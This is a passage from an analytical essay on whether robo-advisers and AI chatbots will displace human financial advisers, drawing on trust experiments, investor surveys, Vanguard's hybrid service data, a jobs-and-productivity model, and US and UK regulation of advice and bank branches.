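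The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants who had not seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. In Logg and colleagues' experiments on appreciation, participants never found out how accurate the advice was, and their preference for algorithms weakened when they compared the algorithm with their own judgement. This matters for robo-advisers because their likely early adopters mostly managed their own investments already.

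*In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle had young adults choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. They found no algorithm aversion, even after the algorithm made mistakes, because participants mostly cared about returns. The experiment involved small stakes and no personal relationship, so it is better evidence about suspicion of algorithms than about attachment to an adviser.

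### What investors tell the people who survey them

Investor surveys show a stronger preference for human advisers than the experiments do, but most of the surveys come from firms with a stake in human advice. Cerulli, which sells research to fund managers and advice firms, surveys Americans with more than $250,000 in financial assets. *Affluent investors still want human advisors despite AI embrace* (Randall, 2026) reports that 85 percent of those surveyed said access to a human adviser was important. The share who wanted online-only advice was 24 percent, down from 37 percent in 2024.

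When Cerulli asked why a human adviser mattered, 47 percent said they felt comfortable with their adviser and 39 percent wanted to ask specific questions about their finances. The money doctors model would predict the emphasis on comfort. Almazora (2026), in *Financial planning is becoming advisors' best tool for long-term client loyalty*, also reports that Cerulli's affluent investors valued comfort and guidance more than portfolio management. In work separate from their study of Vanguard customers' portfolios, Rossi and Utkus found that clients hire human advisers largely for reasons other than maximising returns.

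Among investors who preferred an adviser assisted by AI, the most common reason, given by 45 percent, was being able to ask questions. A language model can also answer questions, so this part of an adviser's appeal looks more vulnerable to automation than the comfort an adviser provides.

Demand for online-only advice fell while language models improved greatly, so better software has not yet made affluent people want to do without a person. Their comfort with AI in a financial relationship also slipped from 39 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *The advisory industry may be all-in on AI, but client skepticism lingers* (2026), and then to 35 percent in 2026. But an investor could say in a survey that access to a person is important and still refuse to pay $5,000 a year for it.

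SIFMA, the trade association of the US securities industry, paid the accounting and consulting firm KPMG to run the study behind *The Future of Investment Advice* (2026), published in October. KPMG surveyed 2,123 investors with at least $100,000 to invest, and *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) reports the main figures. Trust in financial advisers as the primary source of advice rose from 50 to 52 percent in a year, which is within the margin of error for samples of this size. Of the clients who relied on an adviser, 88 percent were satisfied, and satisfaction was clearly lower among people who invested alone.

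Client satisfaction is unsurprising, since unhappy clients tend to leave. The sample also leaves out many of the people robo-advisers were built for. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that the previous year's survey included only people with at least $100,000 and at least a year of investing experience.

Other sponsors have published results that suit them. Vanguard, which sells advice, found that chatbot use appeared to make human advisers more valuable (Almazora, 2026, *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard*). Bank of America, which employs thousands of advisers, found that 47 percent of affluent younger investors used AI for investment research and 65 percent still preferred human advice, according to EMARKETER's *AI is becoming table stakes for wealth management*. These findings may well be right, but firms would have little reason to publicize evidence that their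 clients were ready to leave.

### What people do

Fewer surveys measure behaviour, and their results are mixed. New York Life, an insurer that sells through agents, found that most Americans who consult AI about money don't act on its advice (Randall, 2026, *AI financial advice sparks demand for human advisors among Gen Z*). Similarly, few people in the Verasight survey had invested because of AI.

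In a study by Evergreen.ai, people who already paid for financial advice were the most likely to accept a chatbot's answer without checking it (Almazora, 2026, *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers*). This finding fits the trust explanation badly. Evergreen.ai sells an AI advice app, so it gains from showing that ordinary chatbots need an alternative. The result is still plausible, since people used to delegating to a person may find it easy to delegate to a chatbot.

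Many clients evidently don't trust only their adviser with their money. *Hybrid investors are a retention risk advisors can't afford to ignore* (Randall, 2026) cites data from the research firm Coalition Greenwich showing that nearly a quarter of affluent investors divide their assets between an adviser and a platform where they invest for themselves.

The best behavioural evidence that human advisers matter still comes from Vanguard, where talking to an adviser seemed to help the service win and keep customers. Those customers had previously invested on their own, so they were not just staying with an adviser they already knew.

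### Inertia and tax

In the SIFMA survey, 43 percent of respondents said they were unlikely to switch providers for better digital and AI tools, up from 35 percent in 2025. Their reluctance might reflect trust in their adviser or the bother of filling in transfer forms, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

Some clients have a good tax reason to stay with their current adviser. Suppose a $500,000 account outside a retirement plan contains $200,000 of gains. Moving to a robo-adviser that accepts only its own short list of funds could mean selling everything and paying 15 percent tax on the gains, or $30,000. If the lower fee saves $3,750 a year, recovering that amount would take eight years, although some of the tax would have come due later anyway.

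Some evidence links staying with an adviser to trust. Cerulli (2025) found that 70 percent of affluent investors believed their adviser must always put them first. Of those, 70 percent were satisfied and not looking for a new provider, compared with 41 percent in a group that did not share this belief. But satisfied clients are probably also more inclined to believe this about their adviser, so the belief could be a result of satisfaction as well as a cause.

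First-time investors have no existing investment provider to stay with, so their choices can help separate trust from inertia. JPMorgan finds most of its first-time investors through its branches. This favours trust over inertia as an explanation, though it could equally show that people take whatever their bank offers.

### Payments are easier to trust

People already let software handle most of their money. They pay bills, receive wages and deposit cheques by phone, so it is too broad to say that people won't trust software with money.

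This objection doesn't undermine the money doctors model, because its clients need a trusted manager only to take risk in stocks and can hold a safe investment without help. This fits Wealthfront's growing reliance on its customers' cash. Payments are also easier to check than investment choices. If an app sends $80 instead of $50, the customer can see the mistake that day, but one bad year doesn't show whether a portfolio was badly chosen.

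Newer firms can earn trust with investments too. DBusiness' *FinTech Brands Disrupt Do-it-yourself Investor Landscape* (2026) reports a J.D. Power survey in which younger investors trusted new financial technology brands as much as established ones. The survey covered people who choose their own investments, so it is better evidence of trust in software that carries out orders than in software that gives advice.

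### Age and experience

In surveys, older investors are much less comfortable with AI than younger ones. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Investors remain skeptical of AI in financial advice*, more than 60 percent of affluent investors under 50 surveyed by Cerulli were comfortable with AI in their financial relationships, compared with 42 percent of those in their fifties and 16 percent of those aged 70 or over. If people keep their attitudes as they age, resistance should fade over a few decades. The change would affect advisers late, because their income depends mostly on older clients.

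In the SIFMA survey, however, trust in AI as a primary source of advice fell among Gen Z investors, the youngest adults, from 20 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026. Few people that young have $100,000 to invest, so the group was probably small. If it had 150 people each year, the true fall could be from 2 to 18 points.

Logg and colleagues found no link between age and reliance on the algorithm in their first photograph experiment. But half the participants were 28 or younger, so the result is weak evidence about 70-year-olds.

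Professional experience seems to reduce reliance on algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result. Experienced investors may make the same mistake, though the experiments did not test investment decisions.

Existing clients who delegate everything are the hardest to move to software. Among the investors Cerulli calls "Outsourcers", who tend to be older, only 2 percent preferred a digital service without AI. Among younger people who had been investing alone and were now looking for formal advice, 42 percent were interested in a fully digital service that used AI. If software takes business from advisers, it will probably start with people who don't yet have an adviser.

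## How advisers and software came to work together

Established firms adopted robo-advice by combining it with human advisers. Software took over managing the portfolio and much of the paperwork, while advisers continued to explain plans, handle unusual circumstances and reassure clients when markets fell. Fidelity merged its digital service into a hybrid one, according to The Wealth Advisor. Huang (2026), in *Robos That Come with a Human Touch*, reviewed hybrid services from seven firms, including Merrill Edge and J.P. Morgan's wealth business. Some start-ups also added human advisers. Betterment began as an all-digital service and later included them in its premium plans, while Wealthfront continued to use only software, according to Quartz's *Financial robo advisors are finding that a little human touch*.

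### How Vanguard divides the work

Vanguard's Personal Advisor, which started in 2015, requires at least $50,000. According to Vanguard's *Automated investing with financial advisor support*, a new client answers questions about goals, finances and risk, and the software proposes a portfolio. The client can talk to an adviser before joining and book a call at any time afterwards. Vanguard suggests a call for decisions such as when to claim Social Security, the US state pension, or after events such as a death in the family. Customers with less than $50,000 can use Digital Advisor, which is software only.

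The fees and assets below come from Vanguard's *Building on our low cost investor first legacy* (2026), which also cites a 2024 survey for what a traditional adviser usually charges.

| | Digital Advisor | Personal Advisor | Traditional adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly fee, index funds only | 0.20% at most | 0.35% at most | About 1% |
| Fee on $500,000 | $1,000 | $1,750 | $5,000 |
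| Assets, June 2026 | $31 billion | $456 billion | |

The hybrid service holds almost 15 times as much money as the automated one. The hybrid's account minimum guarantees larger accounts, so the gap overstates how strongly customers prefer a person. Still, most of the money is in the hybrid even though someone with $500,000 could save $750 a year by using the software alone. The hybrid's assets have quadrupled since early 2019, growing about 21 percent a year including market gains. In its early years, most of the money came from existing Vanguard customers who switched.

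Vanguard subtracts what it earns on its own funds from its advisory fee, so Personal Advisor clients pay about 0.30 percent, or $1,500 a year on $500,000. At that rate, an adviser needs 333 such clients to bring in as much as 100 clients paying 1 percent. The low fee therefore depends on each adviser serving far more people, which is possible only because software does the investing.

### Why Schwab closed its hybrid service

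Charles Schwab launched a hybrid service, Intelligent Portfolios Premium, in 2019. Schwab's *SIA HELP PAGE* listed a $25,000 minimum, a one-time planning fee of $300 and a subscription of $30 a month. Because the subscription was flat, it was a smaller percentage of larger accounts. The subscription came to 1.44 percent a year on a $25,000 account, more than a traditional adviser usually charges, and 0.07 percent on a $500,000 account. Schwab was cheaper than Vanguard for accounts above $120,000.

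In December 2025 Schwab announced that it would close its hybrid robo-adviser in early 2026. It kept its basic robo-adviser, which has a $5,000 minimum and no advice fee. In *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (InvestmentNews, 2025), a spokesperson said the firm now had broader ways to offer planning. Mike Watson of Axos Financial, a bank that serves independent advisers, thought the design was at fault because it made the software the main point of contact and the adviser "a paid provider instead of a trusted partner". The low price may also have mattered. Schwab charged a client with $500,000 $360 a year, which is little to spend on a qualified planner, although it also earned money on the cash in these accounts.

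UBS and U.S. Bank closed automated services in 2025 too, and JPMorgan had closed its own the year before, citing weak demand. Josh Brown, who runs an advice firm and has an obvious interest in the outcome, said that "human advisors won", but the evidence is more mixed. Robinhood, a trading app popular with younger investors, gathered $1 billion in seven months for a new automated service that charges 0.25 percent, though its investment chief also wanted to develop a hybrid.

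Schwab kept offering advice. It had $929.8 billion in its advisory programmes in June 2026 and more than 1,200 financial consultants (Schwab, 2026). The $929.8 billion covers much more than automated portfolios, so it doesn't measure how the closed service performed.

### What a good adviser adds to the software

The best evidence on the role of human advisers in hybrid advice comes from Vanguard. In *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025) studied about 50,000 clients between 2014 and 2018. The paper describes its subject as a large US firm, and an earlier draft identifies it as Vanguard, Greig's employer.

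In those years every new client had to speak to an adviser before joining. Vanguard assigned clients to whichever adviser was free for the first call, to balance workloads, so whether a client got a good adviser was close to random. The two groups of clients the researchers compared had similar wealth, portfolios and past returns, and their average ages differed by about a year.

Greig and colleagues rated each adviser by the share of clients who had stayed with the service. They left out the client whose behaviour they were trying to predict, because otherwise that client's decision to quit would count as both cause and result. They then split the advisers at the median.

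| | Advisers who kept more clients | Advisers who kept fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clients still enrolled after one year | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Clients quitting per month | 0.35% | 0.47% |
| Clients quitting after a month of losses | 0.35% | 0.58% |
| Time with the adviser per year | 133 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Client's time on the website per year | 401 minutes | 467 minutes |

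At any given time, clients of the better advisers were about 25 percent less likely to quit. Investment skill can't explain this, because the software chose the portfolios and the adviser's identity had almost no effect on returns. The gap was widest after losses, because a bad month made other advisers' clients noticeably more likely to leave but barely affected clients of the better advisers.

The better advisers scheduled more meetings when markets were calm, while the weaker ones spent more time with clients after prices had fallen, which was too late to keep some of them. In exit interviews, clients of the weaker advisers more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, which suggests nobody had explained the approach well. An extra 18 minutes a year costs about $15 at median adviser pay. But advisers who schedule more calls may also be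 better at talking to people, so ordering everyone to hold longer meetings might achieve less.

Greig and colleagues also fitted a model of how clients decide whether to stay. They estimate that a better adviser is worth as much to the client as an extra return of 0.3 percent a year, about the same as the fee. Around 90 percent of the benefit comes from clients feeling better about being in the service, and very little from greater confidence in the software's returns. This fits the money doctors theory, in which people pay advisers to make risk less frightening. However, these estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so they deserve less weight than the quit rates.

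The study's main limitation is that every client had a human adviser. It compares better advisers with worse ones, so it can't show what would happen if Vanguard removed them all. It also doesn't cover sign-up, where the evidence is Rossi and Utkus's weaker finding that talking to an adviser seemed to help. Staying is not always good for the client, although the advised clients in this sample earned more on average than people who managed their own money.

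### Whether a human name makes people follow the advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, did include a group with no human adviser. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers personal loans as an investment. They trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then judged a set of loans, saw the model's risk ratings and made a final recommendation.

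The bankers' final recommendations differed from the model's in 30 percent of cases but were no more accurate.

A banker's involvement made customers more likely to follow the advice. In autumn 2021, researchers approached people visiting two branches and gave each one €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. A lottery decided whose choices would pay out real money. The 130 customers in the final sample chose once without advice and once with it. The researchers told some that the advice came from an AI, some that it came from a banker working with an AI, and some that it came from a banker.

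On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers' final choices matched that advice 68 percent of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79 percent when a banker was also involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, involving a banker raised the match rate by 15.5 percentage points, with a margin of error running from about 6 to 25 points. The effect was larger for riskier loans.

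Customers followed the banker alone about as often as the banker with an AI. If they had believed that two judges were better than one, they should have followed the pair more often. An online follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's presence mainly increased emotional trust. The customers benefited here because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. A banker's name would presumably have made bad advice more persuasive too.

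The sample was small, and people who visit a branch may like dealing with staff more than other customers do. The study is still better evidence than surveys about trust, because the customers had money at stake and the researchers assigned the adviser at random.

### What AI tools do inside advice firms

Advisers now use AI mostly for work that clients don't see. In a 2025 Fidelity survey, more than two-thirds of wealth management firms used generative AI, and about half of those were still testing it (Greenberg, 2026, *AI is reshaping wealth management hiring, but human advice remains safe*). The software company Salesforce sells an "Agentic Advisor" that prepares meetings, writes notes and drafts follow-up tasks. Randall reports that Rockefeller Capital Management is using Anthropic's Claude for research and meeting preparation.

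Greenberg interviewed the leaders of three advice firms. Ethan Jung, a co-founder of Abundo Wealth, wrote much of its software, and the firm has never hired back-office staff. Jung said its advisers could see more clients because tasks such as note-taking took less time. Andrew Mescon of Ballast Rock Private Wealth has kept its back-office staff but expects to hire fewer people in marketing. He also thinks AI could eventually reduce the need for paraplanners, who prepare financial plans for advisers. Blake Butler of Canterbury Capital sees the clearest effect in routine jobs such as processing transfers and resetting passwords.

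None of the three gave a figure for hours saved or clients per adviser, and all of them sell human advice. They do agree that support work goes first. Lost support jobs don't appear in the official count of advisers, which could stay level while firms employ fewer people overall. Beginners often learn the job as paraplanners, so a firm that stops hiring paraplanners may struggle to find experienced advisers ten years later.

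Automating paperwork can increase the number of clients an adviser serves only up to a limit. Suppose an adviser spends an hour on preparation and notes for every hour with a client. If AI halves the paperwork, each client takes 1.5 hours instead of 2, and the adviser can serve 33 percent more people. If AI removes all of it, the adviser can serve twice as many. To serve more than that, the firm would have to cut the meetings, which seem to be what keeps clients from leaving.

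### When higher productivity costs jobs

If advisers' productivity rises by a small percentage g, and fees fall by the same percentage, then

change in jobs ≈ (demand elasticity − 1) × g.

If productivity rises 10 percent, jobs rise by about 5 percent with an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by about 5 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. The shortcut becomes inaccurate for bigger changes, and dividing the growth in clients by the growth in clients per adviser, as in these two cases, works better.

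| | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per adviser | +50% | +50% |
| Number of clients | +20% | +60% |
| Adviser jobs | 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.80, a fall of 20% | 1.6 ÷ 1.5 = 1.07, a rise of 7% |
| Elasticity, if fees fall by a third | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Share of US adults with an adviser, starting from 27% | 32% | 43% |

The starting share of 27 percent comes from Baeckstrom and Matkovskyy, who give 10 percent for Britain and write that cost and distrust put many people off. Many people without an adviser have little to invest, so there is less room for growth than there first appears to be, and a rise from 27 to 43 percent is a lot to expect from a fee cut of one-third. The number of bank branches grew after the cash machine arrived, but not quite enough to pass the equivalent test.

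Fees may also not fall in step with costs. Traditional advisers still charge about 1 percent although software has made portfolio management much cheaper. If firms keep the whole saving, jobs fall by roughly the full gain in productivity unless demand grows for some other reason. A fuller version of the condition is

change in jobs ≈ other growth in demand + (elasticity × share of the saving passed on − 1) × g.

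### How fast demand could grow

Over the past decade the first term, growth in demand for reasons other than price, probably mattered most, as the population aged and personal accounts replaced company pensions. A company pension pays a fixed amount every month until the retiree dies, but someone with a personal account has to decide how fast to spend it. Ignoring investment returns, $500,000 provides $25,000 a year if it has to last 20 years and about $16,700 if it has to last 30. Nobody knows how long they will live, so people might want advice on how fast to spend their savings even if they are happy to let software choose the funds.

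People who use automated advice still seem open to working with a human adviser. In a 2021 survey, 88 percent of robo-adviser clients said they would consider hiring one, according to InvestmentNews' *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid*. Vanguard paid for the survey, though the respondents did not know that.

McKinsey forecast in 2025 that the US would be short of about 100,000 advisers by 2034 if productivity did not improve. It expected about 110,000 advisers, more than a third of the total, to retire within ten years. If the number of advisers stayed near the official count of 300,000, that shortage would mean demand for 400,000, a third more than today.

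The forecast shortage is calculated at today's productivity, so it is a poor guide to the number of adviser jobs once productivity changes. If demand grows by a third and AI lets each adviser serve 20 percent more clients, jobs rise by 11 percent. If each can serve 50 percent more, jobs fall by 11 percent. The number of jobs stays the same if the gain is one-third, which is what halving the paperwork would bring in the example above.

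That puts advice between the two cases in the table, probably closer to the one with weak demand if AI tools work as well as their sellers hope. Retirements would make a decline easier to manage. A 20 percent fall would eliminate about 60,000 jobs, so if 110,000 people retired, firms would still need to hire about 50,000. Beginners would notice the change more than established advisers.

### Who will advise the mass affluent

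McKinsey's Debasish Patnaik predicts that AI will serve most clients with less than $1 million, and there is a simple economic case for this. If advisers are scarce, firms will drop the smaller accounts first, because they bring in the least revenue. McKinsey's two forecasts are therefore compatible, since a shortage of advisers would push the mass affluent towards software.

Some firms are already shifting towards wealthier clients. Schwab refers some of its customers to independent advisers, who pay to take part. In 2026 it raised the minimum account for a referral from $500,000 to $2 million and then announced a rise to $5 million, as *Schwab Raises the Minimum Account Size for Clients* reports. Schwab said the change matched where the programme was growing fastest. Smaller clients can still use Schwab's own advisers, so this doesn't show that software has replaced anyone.

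Others reply that the same tools make smaller clients affordable to serve. The fund manager T. Rowe Price argues that if AI takes over preparation and analysis, advisers can serve more people without working longer hours. Researchers at King's College London favour a similar arrangement, in which AI drafts the advice and a professional can challenge or override it. People with modest savings also seem to want a human involved. In a survey by UBS, which employs thousands of advisers, nearly half of 2,000 US employees with at least $5,000 to invest preferred to work directly with a professional, and another third wanted a mix of human and digital advice (InvestmentNews, *Workers still want a human touch in financial advice despite digital surge*, 2026).

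Vanguard's hybrid service is stronger evidence for the reply than any survey. The median client in Greig and colleagues' study had about $479,000 with the service, well below Patnaik's threshold, and paid for access to a person. Salim Ramji, Vanguard's chief executive, says that advice is "increasingly becoming a luxury service" and that it shouldn't be.

Combining software with human advisers benefits clients more than advisers. A household with $400,000 that moves from a traditional adviser to a service like Vanguard's still has someone to call, and its yearly fee falls from $4,000 to $1,200. That leaves less than a third as much revenue to pay the adviser. Unless cheaper advice attracts more than three times as many clients, the mass affluent could keep their human advisers while the industry employs far fewer of them.

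## What regulation slowed, and what it did not

Regulation did little to hold back robo-advisers in the US, where they could get a licence from the start. It also did little to keep US branches open, since no US regulator can stop a bank from closing one. It had more effect in Britain, where until 2026 the legal line between guidance and advice discouraged banks from making suggestions to small savers. General chatbots mostly fall outside these rules, so the rules now restrict licensed firms more than their newest competitors.

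### Registering a robo-adviser in the US

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a business that advises people on securities for pay generally has to register. Large advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and small ones with the states. Advisers also owe clients a fiduciary duty to act in their best interest and disclose conflicts. Nothing in the law requires the adviser to be human. In a 2017 press release, the SEC noted that robo-advisers were typically registered and owed the same duties as other registered advisers. The robo-adviser Betterment, which opened in 2010, had to disclose its 2017 client count in a public filing.

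The press release announced staff guidance on robo-advisers that covered disclosure, the questionnaire and compliance. The staff suggested, for example, that the software flag contradictory answers, which is easy to program. Vanguard's service had already passed $36 billion by then, so firms had evidently not waited for the guidance.

Massachusetts came closest to blocking automated advice. In an April 2016 policy statement, included in the law firm Morgan Lewis' collection *Investment Adviser Perspectives*, the state's securities regulator doubted that a fully automated service could meet an adviser's fiduciary duty. The statement applied to firms registering with the state, so it didn't affect the large robo-advisers, which registered with the SEC.

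The cost of registration weighs most on small firms. A start-up that spent $300,000 a year on a compliance officer, lawyers and audits would need $120 million of client money to cover that bill with a 0.25 percent fee. The same bill would have taken only about 1 percent of Betterment's fees in 2017. Compliance costs probably added to the pressure on start-ups to sell themselves, though the cost of finding clients was a much bigger problem.

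One rule made it easier for small online firms to start. According to The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Adopts Amendments to the Internet Adviser Exemption*, the SEC created an exemption in 2002 so that internet advisers with clients all over the country wouldn't need to register in many states. They could register with the SEC instead, even if they managed less than the usual minimum, now about $100 million. Global Relay's *SEC's rule amendments target IAs operating through the internet* quotes Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, saying that nearly half of the examined firms that claimed the exemption did not qualify.

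The SEC (2024) therefore narrowed the exemption. A firm that relies on it now needs a working website that advises more than one client, and must advise all its clients through that website. Before, a firm could advise up to 14 people a year in other ways. The law firm Stradley Ronon notes that an adviser who gives human-directed advice can no longer use the exemption. Firms that lost it had to leave the SEC's register by 29 June 2025 and register with one or more states, according to the National Law Review.

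This rule works against hybrid advice, the one form of automated advice that clearly succeeded. A start-up that wants to offer calls with a person has to register with the states until it manages about $100 million, or about 2,600 clients at Betterment's average account size. But the effect is small. A firm that would have to register in 15 or more states can register with the SEC instead, and Vanguard and Schwab were always far above the threshold. The rule change also came long after the robo-advice forecasts had failed.

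The other US rules mostly raised the cost of human advice. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers, who often earn commissions, to put a household's interest ahead of their own when they recommend an investment. It doesn't cover an app that only carries out orders. The Labor Department issued a stricter rule for retirement savings in 2016, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

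The most expensive regulatory case against a robo-adviser concerned disclosure, a long-standing duty. In 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled robo-advice clients about the cost of the cash in their portfolios. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. The payment equaled about two years of a 0.25 percent fee on the $37 billion that its service managed in 2019. The case made it more expensive to fund automated advice from earnings on clients' cash instead of a fee.

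### The line between guidance and advice in Britain

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, enforces a distinction between advice and guidance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned to study how AI will change household finance, defines regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, which a firm needs authorisation to give. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without recommending one.

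British robo-advisers could get authorisation, and the FCA helped some of them do so. Financial Planning Today reports that a special FCA unit received 137 applications for support from firms developing automated advice and accepted 65.

The line mattered more for banks, which already had the customers. Suppose a bank can see that a customer has kept £40,000 in a current account for five years. It could use its app to explain what an investment fund is, but telling the customer to move £20,000 into a particular fund would be a personal recommendation, and the bank would first have to assess the customer's whole situation. Most banks would rather say nothing than do that for a customer who might bring in £50 a year.

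Mills writes that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in Britain. If savers could earn three percentage points more on it, they are giving up £9 billion a year. Much of that £9 billion is the spread that banks earn on cheap deposits, so banks had a commercial reason as well as a legal one not to suggest that savers move their money. It's hard to tell how much each reason contributed.

### What the ban on commissions can and cannot show

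Before 2013, many British advisers relied on commission from the companies whose products they sold. The Retail Distribution Review, a package of rules that took effect that year, raised the qualifications advisers needed and banned commission on new investment advice, so clients had to agree a fee instead.

If proper advice takes eight hours at £150 an hour, it costs £1,200, which is 0.6 percent of a £200,000 investment and 12 percent of a £10,000 one. With a 3 percent commission, the first client would have paid £6,000 and the second £300, both without receiving a bill. Requiring advisers to state a price gave the wealthier client a reason to bargain and the poorer one a reason to leave.

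In its *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), the FCA thought that advisers' charges had probably risen for at least some clients, though nearly all advisers now met the new standards. Investment Week reported that the regulator conceded some clients had decided advice was poor value once they saw its true cost. The FCA also saw "little evidence" that advice had become much harder to get. But Reichman's *Wheatley* reports that Martin Wheatley, then the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that people with portfolios below a certain size were not getting the same service as before. Both can be true if advisers kept working but spent their time on richer clients.

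The FCA's later evaluation, which Financial Planning Today summarised, looks better for the ban.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | 35,000 in 2012 | 36,400 in 2019 |
| Adults who received advice | 3.1 million in 2017 | 4.1 million in 2019 |
| Money in automated advice services | £0.4 billion in 2016 | £3.2 billion in 2019 |

The 4 percent rise in advisers is measured from 2012, when the count may already have been low. Advisers knew the ban was coming, and some had probably retired early to avoid the exams. At the time of Wheatley's hearing, Britain had several thousand fewer advisers than three years before, although numbers were recovering. The increase in people advised also looks too large for so few extra advisers, since it implies that the average adviser went from about 87 clients to 113 in two years. Survey noise seems a likelier cause than a sudden gain in productivity.

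Economists call a change like this a natural experiment, because the law altered how all advisers earn money at once, regardless of what each client wanted. This one has serious flaws. The commission ban and the tougher exams arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects. In April 2015 the government also gave people much more freedom over their pension savings, which created new demand for advice. There was also no untreated group, so a better test would compare investment advice with mortgages and life insurance, where commission stayed legal.

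The ban does give fairly good evidence that many small savers go without advice when it has a visible price. Ellis reports in *FAMR evaluation* that, of the 14 million British adults with more than £10,000 to invest, 17 percent received regulated advice and half received no support.

Britain's ban on commission also tests the idea that commission-paid salespeople were keeping small savers away from cheap robo-advisers. If they were, the ban should have sent those savers to the software. Seven years later, automated services held £3.2 billion. If the average account was £10,000, that was 320,000 people, while 7 million had money to invest and no support. Per head of population, British services held less than a tenth of what US robo-advisers managed a year later, although commission was still legal in the US. The US total includes hybrid services, and American firms had started earlier, so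 a fair comparison would show a smaller gap. Still, the software did not replace the commission-paid sales that the ban ended. The FCA's 2016 review of the advice market pointed to people's greater awareness of what advice costs and their distrust of financial companies, neither of which the FCA can fix by changing how advisers are paid.

The ban provides no evidence about the effect of the boundary between guidance and advice, because the FCA did not change that boundary until 2026.

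### Targeted support

Targeted support is a new service that lets a firm make a suggestion designed for a group of people with something in common, without assessing each customer individually. A bank could now tell customers in their thirties with a large cash balance and no debts that people like them might consider a particular type of investment account. The regulator, the FCA, published nearly final rules in *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), and its board confirmed them in February 2026.

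The regime began on 6 April 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman counted 207 pages in the policy statement, with more than 100 pages of changes to the FCA's rulebook. Firms must also apply for permission to use the regime. A large bank can absorb the cost of complying more easily than a start-up can.

The UK government had to create a new regulated activity in law before banks could make these suggestions, which is good evidence that the old line was a real constraint and not just an excuse. The service is too new to show whether banks will use it or savers will follow the suggestions. If £300 billion is still in low-interest accounts in a few years, the banks' profit on those deposits will look like a better explanation than regulation.

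### Branch closures

No rule in either country sets how many tellers a bank must employ, so regulation could protect tellers only by protecting branches.

In the US, a bank has to tell its regulator and its customers 90 days before it closes a branch, and post a notice in the branch itself at least 30 days before. The regulator can't refuse. Even if every bank would otherwise have closed its branches overnight, the notice period would have kept open only the closures of the latest 90 days. At the 2020 peak of about 4,000 closures a year, that is

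4,000 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 990 branches,

or about 1 percent of the network. Banks that plan ahead lose nothing at all.

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 is a stronger candidate for a law that slowed branch closures. Regulators grade banks on how well they serve their whole communities, including poorer areas, and a large bank's record of opening and closing branches there counts towards the grade. A bad grade can hold up a merger, so the act gives a bank that wants to buy a rival a reason to keep some branches, though it doesn't forbid any closure.

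Credit unions provide a rough test, because the act doesn't cover them. If the act had been preventing many closures, we would expect credit unions to have closed more branches than banks. Instead credit unions kept their branches, while the commercial banks and savings institutions covered by the act closed many of theirs. But credit unions differ from banks in other ways, since they pay no federal income tax and have no shareholders pressing for higher profits, so the test can't rule out a modest effect. The act may well have saved some branches in poorer areas. Closures clustered in wealthy parts of cities, as the act would encourage, but those areas also had the most overlapping branches.

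Britain's access-to-cash rules came too late to affect most branch closures. Parliament gave the FCA powers in this area in 2023, and the rules took effect in September 2024. Large banks must now check whether a closure would leave local people without a reasonable way to withdraw or deposit cash, and fill any serious gap before the branch closes. A cash machine, a post office or a shared "banking hub" can be enough.

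In its March 2026 report on the limits of its remit, the FCA says people regularly ask it to protect other banking services, which it has no power to do. The government has promised at least 350 banking hubs by the end of this Parliament, or about one for every ten of the roughly 3,500 branches Britain lost between 2019 and 2024.

Branch numbers fell 19 percent in ten years in the US and 34 percent in five years in Britain, where the rules were weaker. That difference is far too large for a 90-day notice requirement to explain, and the Community Reinvestment Act could explain it only if it had protected branches all over the country, not only in poorer areas. The law had a bigger influence on branch numbers earlier, when states let banks open more branches.

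### Who answers for a chatbot's advice

The rules above depend on somebody holding a licence, and it's often unclear whether anyone does when a person asks a general chatbot how to invest £20,000.

The FCA does not treat answers from general tools such as ChatGPT or Claude as regulated advice. People who use these tools can't take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms, or claim from the compensation scheme that pays out when a firm fails. A company that sets up a language model specifically to give financial advice probably does need authorisation. In Britain, responsibility for a mistake therefore depends on who offers the tool.

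| Source of advice | Licence needed? | Who answers for bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser or robo-adviser | Yes | The firm, and the customer can go to the ombudsman |
| Bank using targeted support | Yes | The bank, and the customer can go to the ombudsman |
| Chatbot built to give financial advice | Probably | The firm that offers it |
| General chatbot | No, in the FCA's view | No financial body; consumer law may help |

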